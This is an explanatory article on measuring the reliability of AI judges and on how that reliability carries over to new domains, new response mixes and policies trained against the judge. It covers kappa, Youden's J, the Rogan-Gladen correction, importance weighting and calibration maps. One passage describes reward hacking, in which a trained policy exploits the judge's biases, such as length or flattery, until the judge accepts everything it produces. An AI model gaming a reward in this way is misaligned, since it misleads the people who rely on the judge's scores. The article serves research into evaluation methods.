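# How far the measured reliability of an AI judge carries over to new domains, new responses and policies trained against it

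## What it means to say an AI judge is reliable

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a person. In pointwise judging, it reads one response and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score. In pairwise judging, it reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare models, to inform release decisions and, increasingly, to provide feedback for training new models.

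People use AI judges mostly because they cost less than human ones. A program can check whether code runs or a sum is right, but no simple program can tell whether a medical answer is complete, and the people who can tell are slow and expensive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI judge as a low-cost, scalable alternative to them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces how AI judges came to stand in for people. In 2022 the InstructGPT project collected people's choices between pairs of responses and trained a reward model, a model that outputs only a score, to predict those choices. In 2023 MT-Bench skipped that training step and prompted GPT-4 to compare the responses. AlpacaFarm, from the same year, used such verdicts in place of human feedback in simulated training.

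### From verdict to reward

The model being trained is called the policy. It can be thought of as a distribution over responses to each prompt, so asking it the same question eight times may produce eight different answers. Reinforcement learning shifts this distribution, making responses that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common version of this training turns verdicts into a reward. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The judge receives the prompt, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. For example, a response that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 and misses one worth 3 earns 7/10. The training algorithm samples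 a group of responses to the same prompt (eight in the paper's experiments) and compares their rewards. If all eight earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

No person reads the responses during this training loop, so the choice of judge matters a good deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and science questions with five different judges. Changing only the judge produced a substantial spread in the final scores.

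### Measuring a judge against people

Researchers measure how good a judge is by using a calibration set of responses that people have labelled and the judge has scored. If the labels are "good" and "bad", sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad responses that it rejects. Both are needed because a judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0.

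Youden's J puts the two together:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

At J = 1 the judge makes no errors. At J = 0 it accepts good and bad responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that J is also the fraction of the true difference between two models' rates of good responses that appears in the judge's acceptance rates. For example, a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 has J = 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6. If one model gives good responses 50% of the time and another 60%, the judge will accept 60% of the first model's responses and 66% of the second's. The true gap of ten points shrinks to six, but anyone who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for this.

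Published evaluations more often give the agreement rate, the plain share of items on which the judge and the human label coincide. Its weakness is that two raters can coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its overall rate of saying yes but assigned the yeses at random. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, compare it to flipping two coins, which match about half the time. In their own example, two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog should breed, and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because nearly every eye passed and two examiners who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. When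 the researchers rebalanced the data so that passes and fails were about equal, but kept the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

### Consistency and probability calibration

In educational and psychological testing, reliability usually means the consistency of scores when the same procedure is repeated, which is how AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* uses the word. An exam marked twice with the same wrong answer key is perfectly reliable in that sense, but the wrong key damages the exam's validity, meaning whether the marks measure what they should. The reliability most people need from an AI judge is closer to validity, because it depends on how well the judge's verdicts match human labels on a stated population of prompts and responses.

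A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small open models by having each score 300 responses three times on a 100-point scale. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were about 23 points higher. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so noisy labels cannot explain the gap. Both models were weak judges by current standards, and the responses came from a tiny model, so the size of the gap may not carry over to newer systems.

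*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found the same pattern in a broader test of 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on three benchmarks. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest score of 0.992 out of 1. On JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with objectively correct answers, it picked the right response 64.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.289. Part of the problem was position bias, which can be highly repeatable even though it leads to wrong answers. When shown each pair in both orders, the judge picked the response in one position about 69% of the time instead of half.

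Consistency still matters, since a judge whose verdict flips from call to call cannot match a fixed label every time. But it is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy or its usefulness in training, which are themselves related but separate. When Zhang and colleagues asked the same judges for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false verdict, consistency rose in seven of eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, accuracy fell in all four settings where they measured it. They took the correct answers from a majority vote of three stronger models rather than from people. Yet policies trained on those less accurate ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer scores leave fewer ties for the training algorithm to discard.

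Human labels can also be unreliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three recent AI judges scored legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09 for comprehensiveness, where 0 is chance), but each judge correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The study takes this as a warning against substituting judges for people, which seems fair, but the annotators disagreed so much that there was hardly a human standard to match. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues more generally that researchers agree on little about how to collect human judgments and that the judgments may themselves be invalid, which is a problem for every sensitivity or kappa calculated from them.

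Another property is probability calibration, which is distinct from the calibration set. Some judges give a probability with or instead of a verdict. Their probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the responses are good, so that 80% of the responses scored at 0.8 are good. These probabilities are often too high. In one experiment in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge compared 490 pairs and estimated the probability that the first response would win. When it gave a probability of 80% or more, the average was 88%, but the first response won 76% of the time. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that most of its judges were approximately calibrated. The worst, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident by about ten points.

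A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. If 90% of responses are good, a judge that scores every response 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A judge that scores every good response 0.6 and every bad one 0.5 is poorly calibrated, but a cutoff of 0.55 classifies every response correctly.

### One judge, three populations

If the earlier judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, grades 1,000 responses of which half are good, it accepts 450 of the 500 good ones and rejects 350 of the 500 bad ones. It therefore agrees with the human labels on 800 responses, a rate of 0.80. It accepts 600 responses overall, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

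If the same judge grades 1,000 responses of which 900 are good, it accepts 810 of those and rejects 70 of the 100 bad ones, so agreement rises to 0.88. With 900 good responses and 840 accepted in all, chance agreement rises to 0.772 and kappa falls to 0.108/0.228, or 0.47. The two measures move in opposite directions even though the judge has not changed. The table adds a population where only a tenth of the responses are good.

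| Share of responses that are good | Agreement | Kappa | Youden's J | Share of accepted responses that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 96% |

The agreement of 0.88 is lower than the 0.90 that a judge accepting everything would score on the same population, though it looks like the best figure in its column. Relying on agreement can therefore lead people to pick the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues describe two candidates for spotting safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the labelled examples. One caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. The other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most of the responses are harmless. The first has higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, and J is the better guide for comparing how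 often models misbehave.

J is 0.60 in every row of the table only because the example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice they may change from one group to another, which medicine has long known as the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among patients with lower blood pressure, a positive result was 17 times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it, compared with 3.8 times as likely among patients with high blood pressure.

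An AI judge is open to the same effect, because its specificity is an average over the bad responses in the calibration set. If a judge rejects 95% of responses with a plain mistake but only 20% of fluent responses that rest on an invented source, its specificity is 0.70 when the calibration set has twice as many of the first kind as the second. When the proportions are reversed, specificity is 0.45, and J falls from 0.60 to 0.35. A claim that a judge is reliable therefore has to specify the population of prompts and responses it covers.

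### What can change after the measurement

A calibration set measures one judge on one mix of subjects and one mix of responses, at one date. The subject matter, the source of the responses, the judge, and the policy being trained can all change after that.

A judge's measured reliability can change a lot from one subject to another. Among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, and its kappa fell from 0.465 to 0.283. Some of that difference arises because MT-Bench labels record human preferences, while JudgeBench labels record correct answers. The top judges on MT-Bench also scored so close together that ranking fifth meant little.

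An AI judge may score one model's responses more leniently than another's, so Collot and colleagues want any labelled set to include responses from several models.

Companies update the models they host, sometimes without notice, so a judge can change after its reliability is measured. Norman and colleagues warn that their figures cover only five weeks in March and April 2026. Rewording the prompt can also change a judge's verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues had judges give the verdict before the written critique instead of after it, the judges recognised more of the criteria that responses met and fewer of those that responses missed.

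In all of these cases, the change has no particular connection to the judge's mistakes. A move from medicine to law might raise the error rate or lower it. Training a policy against the judge is different, because the policy learns to produce the responses the judge scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term for things like length or flattery, and noise. Training rewards the policy for raising this sum, so it rewards an increase in bias as much as an equal increase in quality.

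In the worked example, the judge accepted 450 good responses and 150 bad ones. Suppose training continues until the policy produces only responses like those 600. Training has helped, because the share of good responses has risen from 50% to 75%. But the judge accepts everything the policy now produces, so its specificity and J are both 0 on those outputs, although its J on the calibration set would still be 0.60. The remaining bad responses are the kind the judge accepted from the start, so its verdicts can't help remove them.

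## When a measured reliability may be carried over to new cases

People measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity so that they can then use it on responses nobody has labelled. That step is an inference with two premises:

1. On the calibration set, the judge accepted 90% of the good responses and rejected 70% of the bad ones.
2. The judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly good.

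It follows that the judge will also accept 90% of the good responses and reject 70% of the bad ones among the new cases.

Anyone can check the calibration figures by counting, and more labels make them more precise. The conclusion relies almost entirely on the invariance premise, the claim about what the judge's errors depend on. Read literally, the premise means that once a response's quality is fixed, its length, subject, style and author make no difference to the judge. Probably no judge meets that standard. The conclusion only requires the judge to be right as often on the new good responses as on the good ones in the calibration set, and likewise for the bad ones. But the calibration set alone can't show this, however large it is.

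Researchers often don't check whether a judge's measured error rates hold for new cases. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. It had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs, and the researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The calibration set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study describes the transfer to such pairs as "a plausible but untested assumption". Testing it would have required more human labelling, which an AI judge is meant to reduce.

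### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the premise holds, the judge's acceptance rate on new cases reveals how many of them are good. Let θ be the share of good responses. The judge accepts a fraction of those equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly accepts a fraction of the bad ones equal to 1 − specificity:

acceptance rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Since J is sensitivity + specificity − 1, collecting the terms in θ gives:

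acceptance rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. If a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 accepts 54% of a new batch, the corrected share of good responses is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.40.

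Dividing by J also magnifies errors. When J is 0.6, an error of three points in the acceptance rate becomes an error of five points in the answer. When J is 0.1, it becomes an error of thirty points, and when J is 0, the formula is undefined.

### What the correction can withstand

Lee and colleagues prove that the correction stays valid on a different test set if the probability of each verdict, given the true label, is the same as on the calibration set. The share of good responses can be completely different. This is useful because developers often build calibration sets to expose a judge's errors, label them once, and apply the results to new batches of varying quality.

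Their simulation compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with other ways of using the same labels. They fixed the judge at sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 and generated test sets of 1,000 responses, half of them good. They varied the share of good responses in a 200-response calibration set from 25% to 75%, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout, but two alternatives were biased whenever the calibration and test sets had different shares of good responses. The prediction-powered estimate takes the raw acceptance rate on the new cases and adds the average difference between label and verdict on the calibration set. Conditional calibration measures what share of accepted responses and what share of rejected responses were good in the calibration set, then applies both shares to the new verdicts.

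The table shows what each formula gives on average at the two ends of that range. The right answer is 0.50 in every case.

| Estimate | What must match between calibration set and new cases | Calibration set 25% good | Calibration set 75% good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rate | Nothing, but the judge's errors must cancel out | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Acceptance rates among good and among bad responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
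| Prediction-powered | Average difference between label and verdict | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Conditional calibration | Share of accepted, and of rejected, responses that are good | 0.32 | 0.66 |

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the same claim by varying the share of good responses in the calibration set while keeping the test set at about 51% good. The average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method, which converts judge scores into probabilities, was off by 0.14 when 30% of the calibration set was good and by 0.14 in the opposite direction when 70% was. This is good evidence for the Rogan-Gladen correction, especially because the paper proposes a rival method.

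Both tests changed only the balance of good and bad responses, though, and Lee and colleagues' simulation fixed the judge's error rates to be the same on both sets. Neither shows whether a real judge's error rates will hold on new cases. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type may affect the judge differently across datasets. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group's results and then combining them. This only works for features that can be identified without a human label. A program can count words, but a human labeller usually has to check whether a response cites an invented source.

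There is also reason to doubt that the balance of good and bad responses often changes without the responses changing in other ways. In medicine, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein warned in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent a test's performance. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that tests misclassify patients near the diagnostic cut-off most often, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how many such patients there are. Response quality is also a matter of degree. If a batch has more good responses because all of them are a little better, the remaining bad ones will tend to be close to acceptable, and the judge will probably accept a larger share of them.

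### A worked failure

Suppose the judge's measured sensitivity is 0.9 and its measured specificity is 0.7, as before. On the new cases, its sensitivity is still 0.9, but the bad responses are more persuasive and its specificity is 0.5. The true share of good responses is 0.40.

Suppose a judge accepted 90% of good responses and rejected 70% of bad ones when its reliability was measured, but rejects only 50% of bad ones in a new batch where 40% of responses are good. It accepts 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.66 of the batch. Correcting with the old rates gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.60, so the estimated share of good responses is 60% when the true share is 40%. Had the old rates held, the judge would have accepted 0.54 of the batch and the correction would have returned exactly 0.40.

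Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for the size of this error. He had in mind people who measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's, but the algebra is the same for any two sets of cases:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / measured J

Here the sensitivity has not changed and the specificity has fallen by 0.2, so the error is 0.60 × 0.2 / 0.6, or +0.20.

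In this example the corrected figure is closer to the truth than the raw 0.66, but only by luck. If the new bad responses are instead easy to spot and specificity rises to 0.9, the judge accepts 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, which is close to the true rate of 0.40. The correction, which still uses the old specificity of 0.7, turns this into (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.20. The corrected estimate is now much worse than the uncorrected one, even though the judge has become more accurate.

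The judge's output would not reveal either mistake, because with its old error rates the judge would also accept 66% of a batch that was 60% good. At the measured rates, the acceptance rate has to lie between 0.30, when every response is bad, and 0.90, when every response is good. Only a rate outside that range, by more than sampling error allows, would show that the error rates have changed. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces any estimated share of good responses below 0 or above 1 with 0 or 1, so its users need to check the estimate before that step to see the warning.

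Small changes in a judge's error rates bias an estimate most when the thing being counted is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses AI labelling of banned content on a platform, where false positives cause most of the bias when violations are rare. If 1% of content breaks a rule, and an AI labeller catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, it flags 2.9% of all content. Correcting for these error rates gives the true figure of 1%. If the labeller's false positive rate is actually 3%, the same correction, which still assumes 2%, gives 2.1%, more than double the true figure. Few audits would be large enough to detect a change from 2% to 3%.

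The same paper points out that a calibration set can have the wrong error rates even when it comes from the right platform. A platform that wants to know how often users see banned content has to weight each item by its views. If widely seen items are harder to label, error rates from an unweighted sample will be wrong for the correction.

### Error rates that moved with the prompt

How much error rates move in practice has to be measured, and they can apparently move with quite minor changes. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, using six kinds of prompt. Some mentioned the invented thing neutrally and others insisted that it was real. An automatic scorer flagged responses that made unsupported claims, using fixed rules and passing ambiguous responses to an AI judge. Another language model,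 Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels.

Across 288 responses, the scorer had a high F1 score (which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of unsupported claims it caught) of 0.916 out of 1. But the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each prompt had only 48 responses, and the differences between prompts were not statistically significant, so these figures suggest that the rate of wrong flags may vary by prompt but don't establish it.

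A larger part of the study gives firmer evidence. Crayton compared the same 300 combinations of model and question under different prompts. A prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, a rise that could have been zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). So changing only the wording of the prompt was enough to distort the comparison the study was designed to make.

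For another pair of prompts, measuring error rates separately for each prompt gave a correction in the right direction, but it was too uncertain to use. The difference between the prompts was 11.3 points according to the scorer and 7.0 according to the reference labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using rates from 48 responses per prompt, gave 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The reference labels also came from a model, so these results concern agreement with a stronger judge, which may differ from agreement with people.

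### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Statisticians distinguish two ways new cases can differ from old ones. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its true label stays the same. For example, a calibration set might consist mostly of short answers and the new batch mostly of long ones. In conditional shift, the relation itself changes. For example, a medical guideline might be revised, so that an answer labelled good last year is now wrong. The relation also changes when one set of labels records what people preferred and another records what was factually correct.

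Covariate shift can break the invariance premise even when the judge and the labelling standard stay the same. This happened with the judge whose specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.45 once fluent responses with invented sources outnumbered plain mistakes. Each response has the same true label as before and the judge treats it the same way, but the Rogan-Gladen correction would now use the wrong specificity.

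### Weighting old cases to look like new ones

Importance weighting is the standard remedy for covariate shift. It counts each labelled case more heavily if cases like it are common in the new batch, and less heavily if they are rare. The weight is a ratio:

weight of a case = how common it is among the new cases / how common it is among the old ones

Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration responses are short and 20 are long. The judge agrees with human labels on 90% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones, so its overall agreement is 0.84. If a new batch is 20% short and 80% long, each short calibration response gets a weight of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and each long one a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The weighted agreement is 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 4 × 0.60 = 0.66, which estimates the judge's agreement on the new batch without any new human labels.

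Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because most of it now depends on the 20 long responses. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 31, so the 100 labels give roughly the precision of 31 equally weighted labels.

Weighting also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the new batch must appear in the calibration set. If the calibration set had no long responses, the weight for a long response would require dividing by zero. Even with overlap, some kinds of cases can be so rare in the calibration set that one or two of them determine the result.

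With real text, nobody knows how common each response is, so researchers estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and converting its confidence into a ratio. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tried this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, as part of a study of 1,176 transfers between domains. They carried over an adjustment meant to improve a judge's probability calibration and measured the result with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

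The first test used an artificial covariate shift, where weighting had to matter if the method worked. The method did work, as weighting improved the adjustment's result from 0.324 to 0.256 with estimated weights and to 0.257 with the true ones. When the relation between score and label changed instead, weighting made almost no difference (0.314 without and 0.313 with), as the theory predicts. It also made no difference on real moves between domains, such as from maths problems to summaries, where the result was 0.362 with and without weights.

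Lack of overlap seems to be the reason. In the typical transfer, the classifier could separate the two domains perfectly from the wording of the questions, so no old question resembled a new one more than the others did. The 24 old cases therefore got nearly equal weights, with an effective sample size of 23.9. The weighting had almost no effect, although an effective sample size so close to the full count would normally be reassuring. Afrin and Shihab described the questions only by their words and word pairs, and a richer description might reveal overlap that theirs missed.

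### Why unlabelled cases cannot guarantee a repair

Afrin and Shihab prove that a method that uses the new responses and the judge's scores on them, but no new labels, cannot guarantee how reliable the judge is on those responses unless it assumes something about how the new labels relate to the new cases.

The proof uses a new batch in which every case looks the same and gets the same score from the judge. A quarter of these cases are good in one possible world, and three quarters are good in the other. A method given only the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data has the same information in both worlds, so it must return the same probability, q, that a case is good. If q is 0.25, it is right in the first world and off by 0.50 in the second. The best compromise is 0.50, which is off by 0.25 in each, so any method must be off by at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds.

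The worked example of a failure has the same structure. The judge accepts 66% of a batch both if 60% of it is good and the old error rates hold, and if 40% is good and specificity has fallen to 0.5. More unlabelled responses would make the 66% estimate more precise but would not show which of these is true. The argument also applies to covariate shift without overlap, because the old labels do not constrain what is true of cases unlike any in the old set.

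This is a worst-case result, so a method may still work if its assumption holds. Afrin and Shihab tested one that estimates the new share of good responses from unlabelled scores, assuming that the distribution of scores has not changed within the good responses or within the bad ones. This is the invariance premise applied to scores instead of verdicts. In an artificial shift where only the share of good responses changed, the method improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. On real transfers between domains, it did slightly worse on average than leaving the judge's scores alone, and it made the scores worse in 49% of cases.

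This is one of the few direct tests of the premise on real changes of domain, and the premise held up poorly. The test was a hard one, though. The judges were small open models, the labels came from automatic rules, and each adjustment was fitted on only 24 labelled cases, so some of the failure may be noise. A frontier judge might have steadier error rates, but that would need to be tested.

### Prediction-powered estimates

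If people can label some of the new responses, the invariance premise is unnecessary. Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample of the new cases with the judge's verdicts on all of them. In the worked failure, the judge accepts 66% of the new batch. Suppose people label a random sample of the batch and find that 43% are good, while the judge accepted 68% of the same sample. The judge's acceptance rate was 25 points too high, so the estimate is 0.66 − 0.25 = 0.41, close to the true 0.40. The verdicts on the full batch improved the estimate by showing that the sample was slightly better than average.

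The same formula failed in Lee and colleagues' simulation because the labels came from a calibration set with a different share of good responses than the batch being measured. It works here because the labels come from that batch.

A refinement, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor, λ:

estimate = share good in the labelled sample + λ × (acceptance rate on the full batch − acceptance rate on the labelled sample)

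The simple version sets λ at 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. As Fiedler explains, λ shrinks towards zero when J does, so the estimate ignores a useless judge and relies on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so it becomes very unstable as J approaches zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches for yes-or-no verdicts and found that PPI++ used the data more efficiently.

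Its drawback is that each new population needs its own labels. Fiedler shows that if the labelled set comes from elsewhere, the estimator is unbiased only when λ equals 1/J. The formula then reduces algebraically to the Rogan-Gladen correction, which assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both populations. A new population therefore needs either fresh labels or stable error rates, whichever estimator is used.

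Stable error rates would let a developer label once and measure many times. Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's J on the old and new populations before reusing the old rates. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer should not reuse them. If it includes zero, the rates may still differ by an amount the sample was too small to detect. The comparison requires labels from the new population, so the developer loses much of the saving in labeling the first time and starts to recover it only in later evaluations with the same judge and models.

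## The same judge in other domains

A developer who has checked a judge on medical questions will often want to use it on legal ones too. Domain transfer means changing the task or subject while keeping the same judge and prompt. The developer hopes that the judge will still rank responses reliably and that its scores will still mean the same thing, but either can fail without the other.

A judge ranks well if it scores good responses above bad ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good response scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge is calibrated if its scores match the probability that a response is good.

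Suppose a judge scores good medical answers 0.9 and bad ones 0.6, but good legal answers 0.6 and bad ones 0.3. It always ranks good answers above bad ones within each subject, so it can still pick the best of several legal answers. But a cutoff of 0.75, which correctly separates the good medical answers from the bad, rejects every legal answer.

Rescaling that keeps scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can restore the meaning of a judge's scores but can't fix a bad ranking. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They recommend rescaling when a judge of language tasks uses the scale differently from people. On vision tasks, they found that the judges were measuring something different from what people measured, which rescaling can't fix.

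### Choosing a judge on one benchmark and using it on another

In the 21-judge study by Norman and colleagues, a judge's rank on one set of tasks was a poor guide to its rank on another. The largest change was Llama 3.3 70B's fall between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which is 15 places in the results table, although the abstract gives the maximum as 14. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third to thirteenth, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the three benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three.

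Some of this movement is noise, because the kappas on MT-Bench are close together, ranging from 0.376 to 0.511, compared with 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, so a developer who compared them only on MT-Bench would have had no reason to pay for the newest.

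The rest of the change is harder to dismiss. Between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.875 while Llama's fell, so the new benchmark did not make the task uniformly harder or easier for every judge. A correction based on how one judge's reliability changed between domains could therefore go in the wrong direction for another judge.

### Temperature and Platt scaling

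When the ranking holds up but the scores don't, the standard repair is to fit a simple map from old scores to new ones on some labelled cases. The two commonest maps work on the logit of a score s, which is ln(s / (1 − s)), the logarithm of its odds:

temperature scaling: new logit = logit(s) / T

Platt scaling: new logit = a × logit(s) + b

Fitting means choosing the T, or the a and b, that make the labels most probable. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, temperature scaling takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can only make a judge more or less confident. Platt scaling can also shift every score up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −1.1, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.5 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25.

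Afrin and Shihab, whose work on importance weighting came up earlier, tested whether such maps still work in a new domain. They used eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and code, with 40 questions in each. A small model answered the questions, and each judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer before giving a score between 0 and 1. Eight domains make 56 ordered pairs of an old domain and a new one, so each judge was tested on 56 transfers. That gave 448 transfers for eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters, 224 for four judges of 7 to 9 billion, and 56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first eight judges also scored answers from a second generator, another small model, which added 448 transfers for a total of 1,176.

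In the main 448 transfers, the raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 0.5 every time. The ranking was also weak, with an average AUROC of 0.611. The AUROC typically changed by 0.117 from one domain to the next.

For each transfer, they fitted maps on 24 labelled cases from the old domain and tested them on 24 cases from the new one. For comparison, they also fitted the same kinds of map on 16 other cases from the new domain. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the rescaled scores had a worse Brier score on the test cases than the raw scores. A harm rate of 0.34 means that rescaling made the Brier score worse in about 150 of the 448 transfers. The harm rate counts a tiny loss the same as a large one, so the table also gives the average change in Brier score, where a negative number is an improvement.

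| Map | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate, second generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 from the old domain | −0.052 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Temperature | 24 from the old domain | −0.147 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Temperature | All domains except the new one, pooled | −0.163 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | −0.136 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

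The two harm rates in the paper's headline comparison, 0.34 and 0.09, come from setups that differ in both the source of the labels and the type of calibration map. With Platt scaling, new labels cut the harm rate from 0.34 to 0.12. With temperature scaling, they cut it from 0.13 to 0.09, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. A good part of the headline gap therefore comes from how poorly Platt scaling transfers.

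The likely reason is that the shift, b, depends on how often answers were right in the old domain. If the judge scored generously in a domain where most answers were wrong, b lowers every score, even in a new domain where most answers are right. In a fifth of the fits on old domains, a fell almost to zero, so the map gave nearly every response the same probability. When the researchers fitted Platt scaling on the other domains and accepted responses scoring at least 0.5, the share accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the expected cost of the decisions rose.

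Reusing calibration from an old domain seems to hurt better judges more. The 7-to-9-billion-parameter judges had better raw scores, averaging 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made them worse on average, with a harm rate of 0.55. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved the score by 0.052 and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. Sonnet 4.5 is a single judge, so the trend is only suggestive.

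The study also had only 24 test cases per transfer, so any single result is noisy, although new-domain temperature scaling was the best or tied-best method in all ten random splits of the data. The labels came from automatic rules instead of people, and in summarisation a small model decided most of them. The judges also had a reference answer to compare against, which most judges of open-ended work lack.

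### The accuracy gap as a warning signal

One possible predictor of whether a judge will transfer badly to a new domain is the accuracy gap, the difference between the share of a model's answers that are correct in the old domain and the share in the new one. If 70% of the answers are right in reading comprehension and 30% are right in mathematics, the gap is 40 percentage points.

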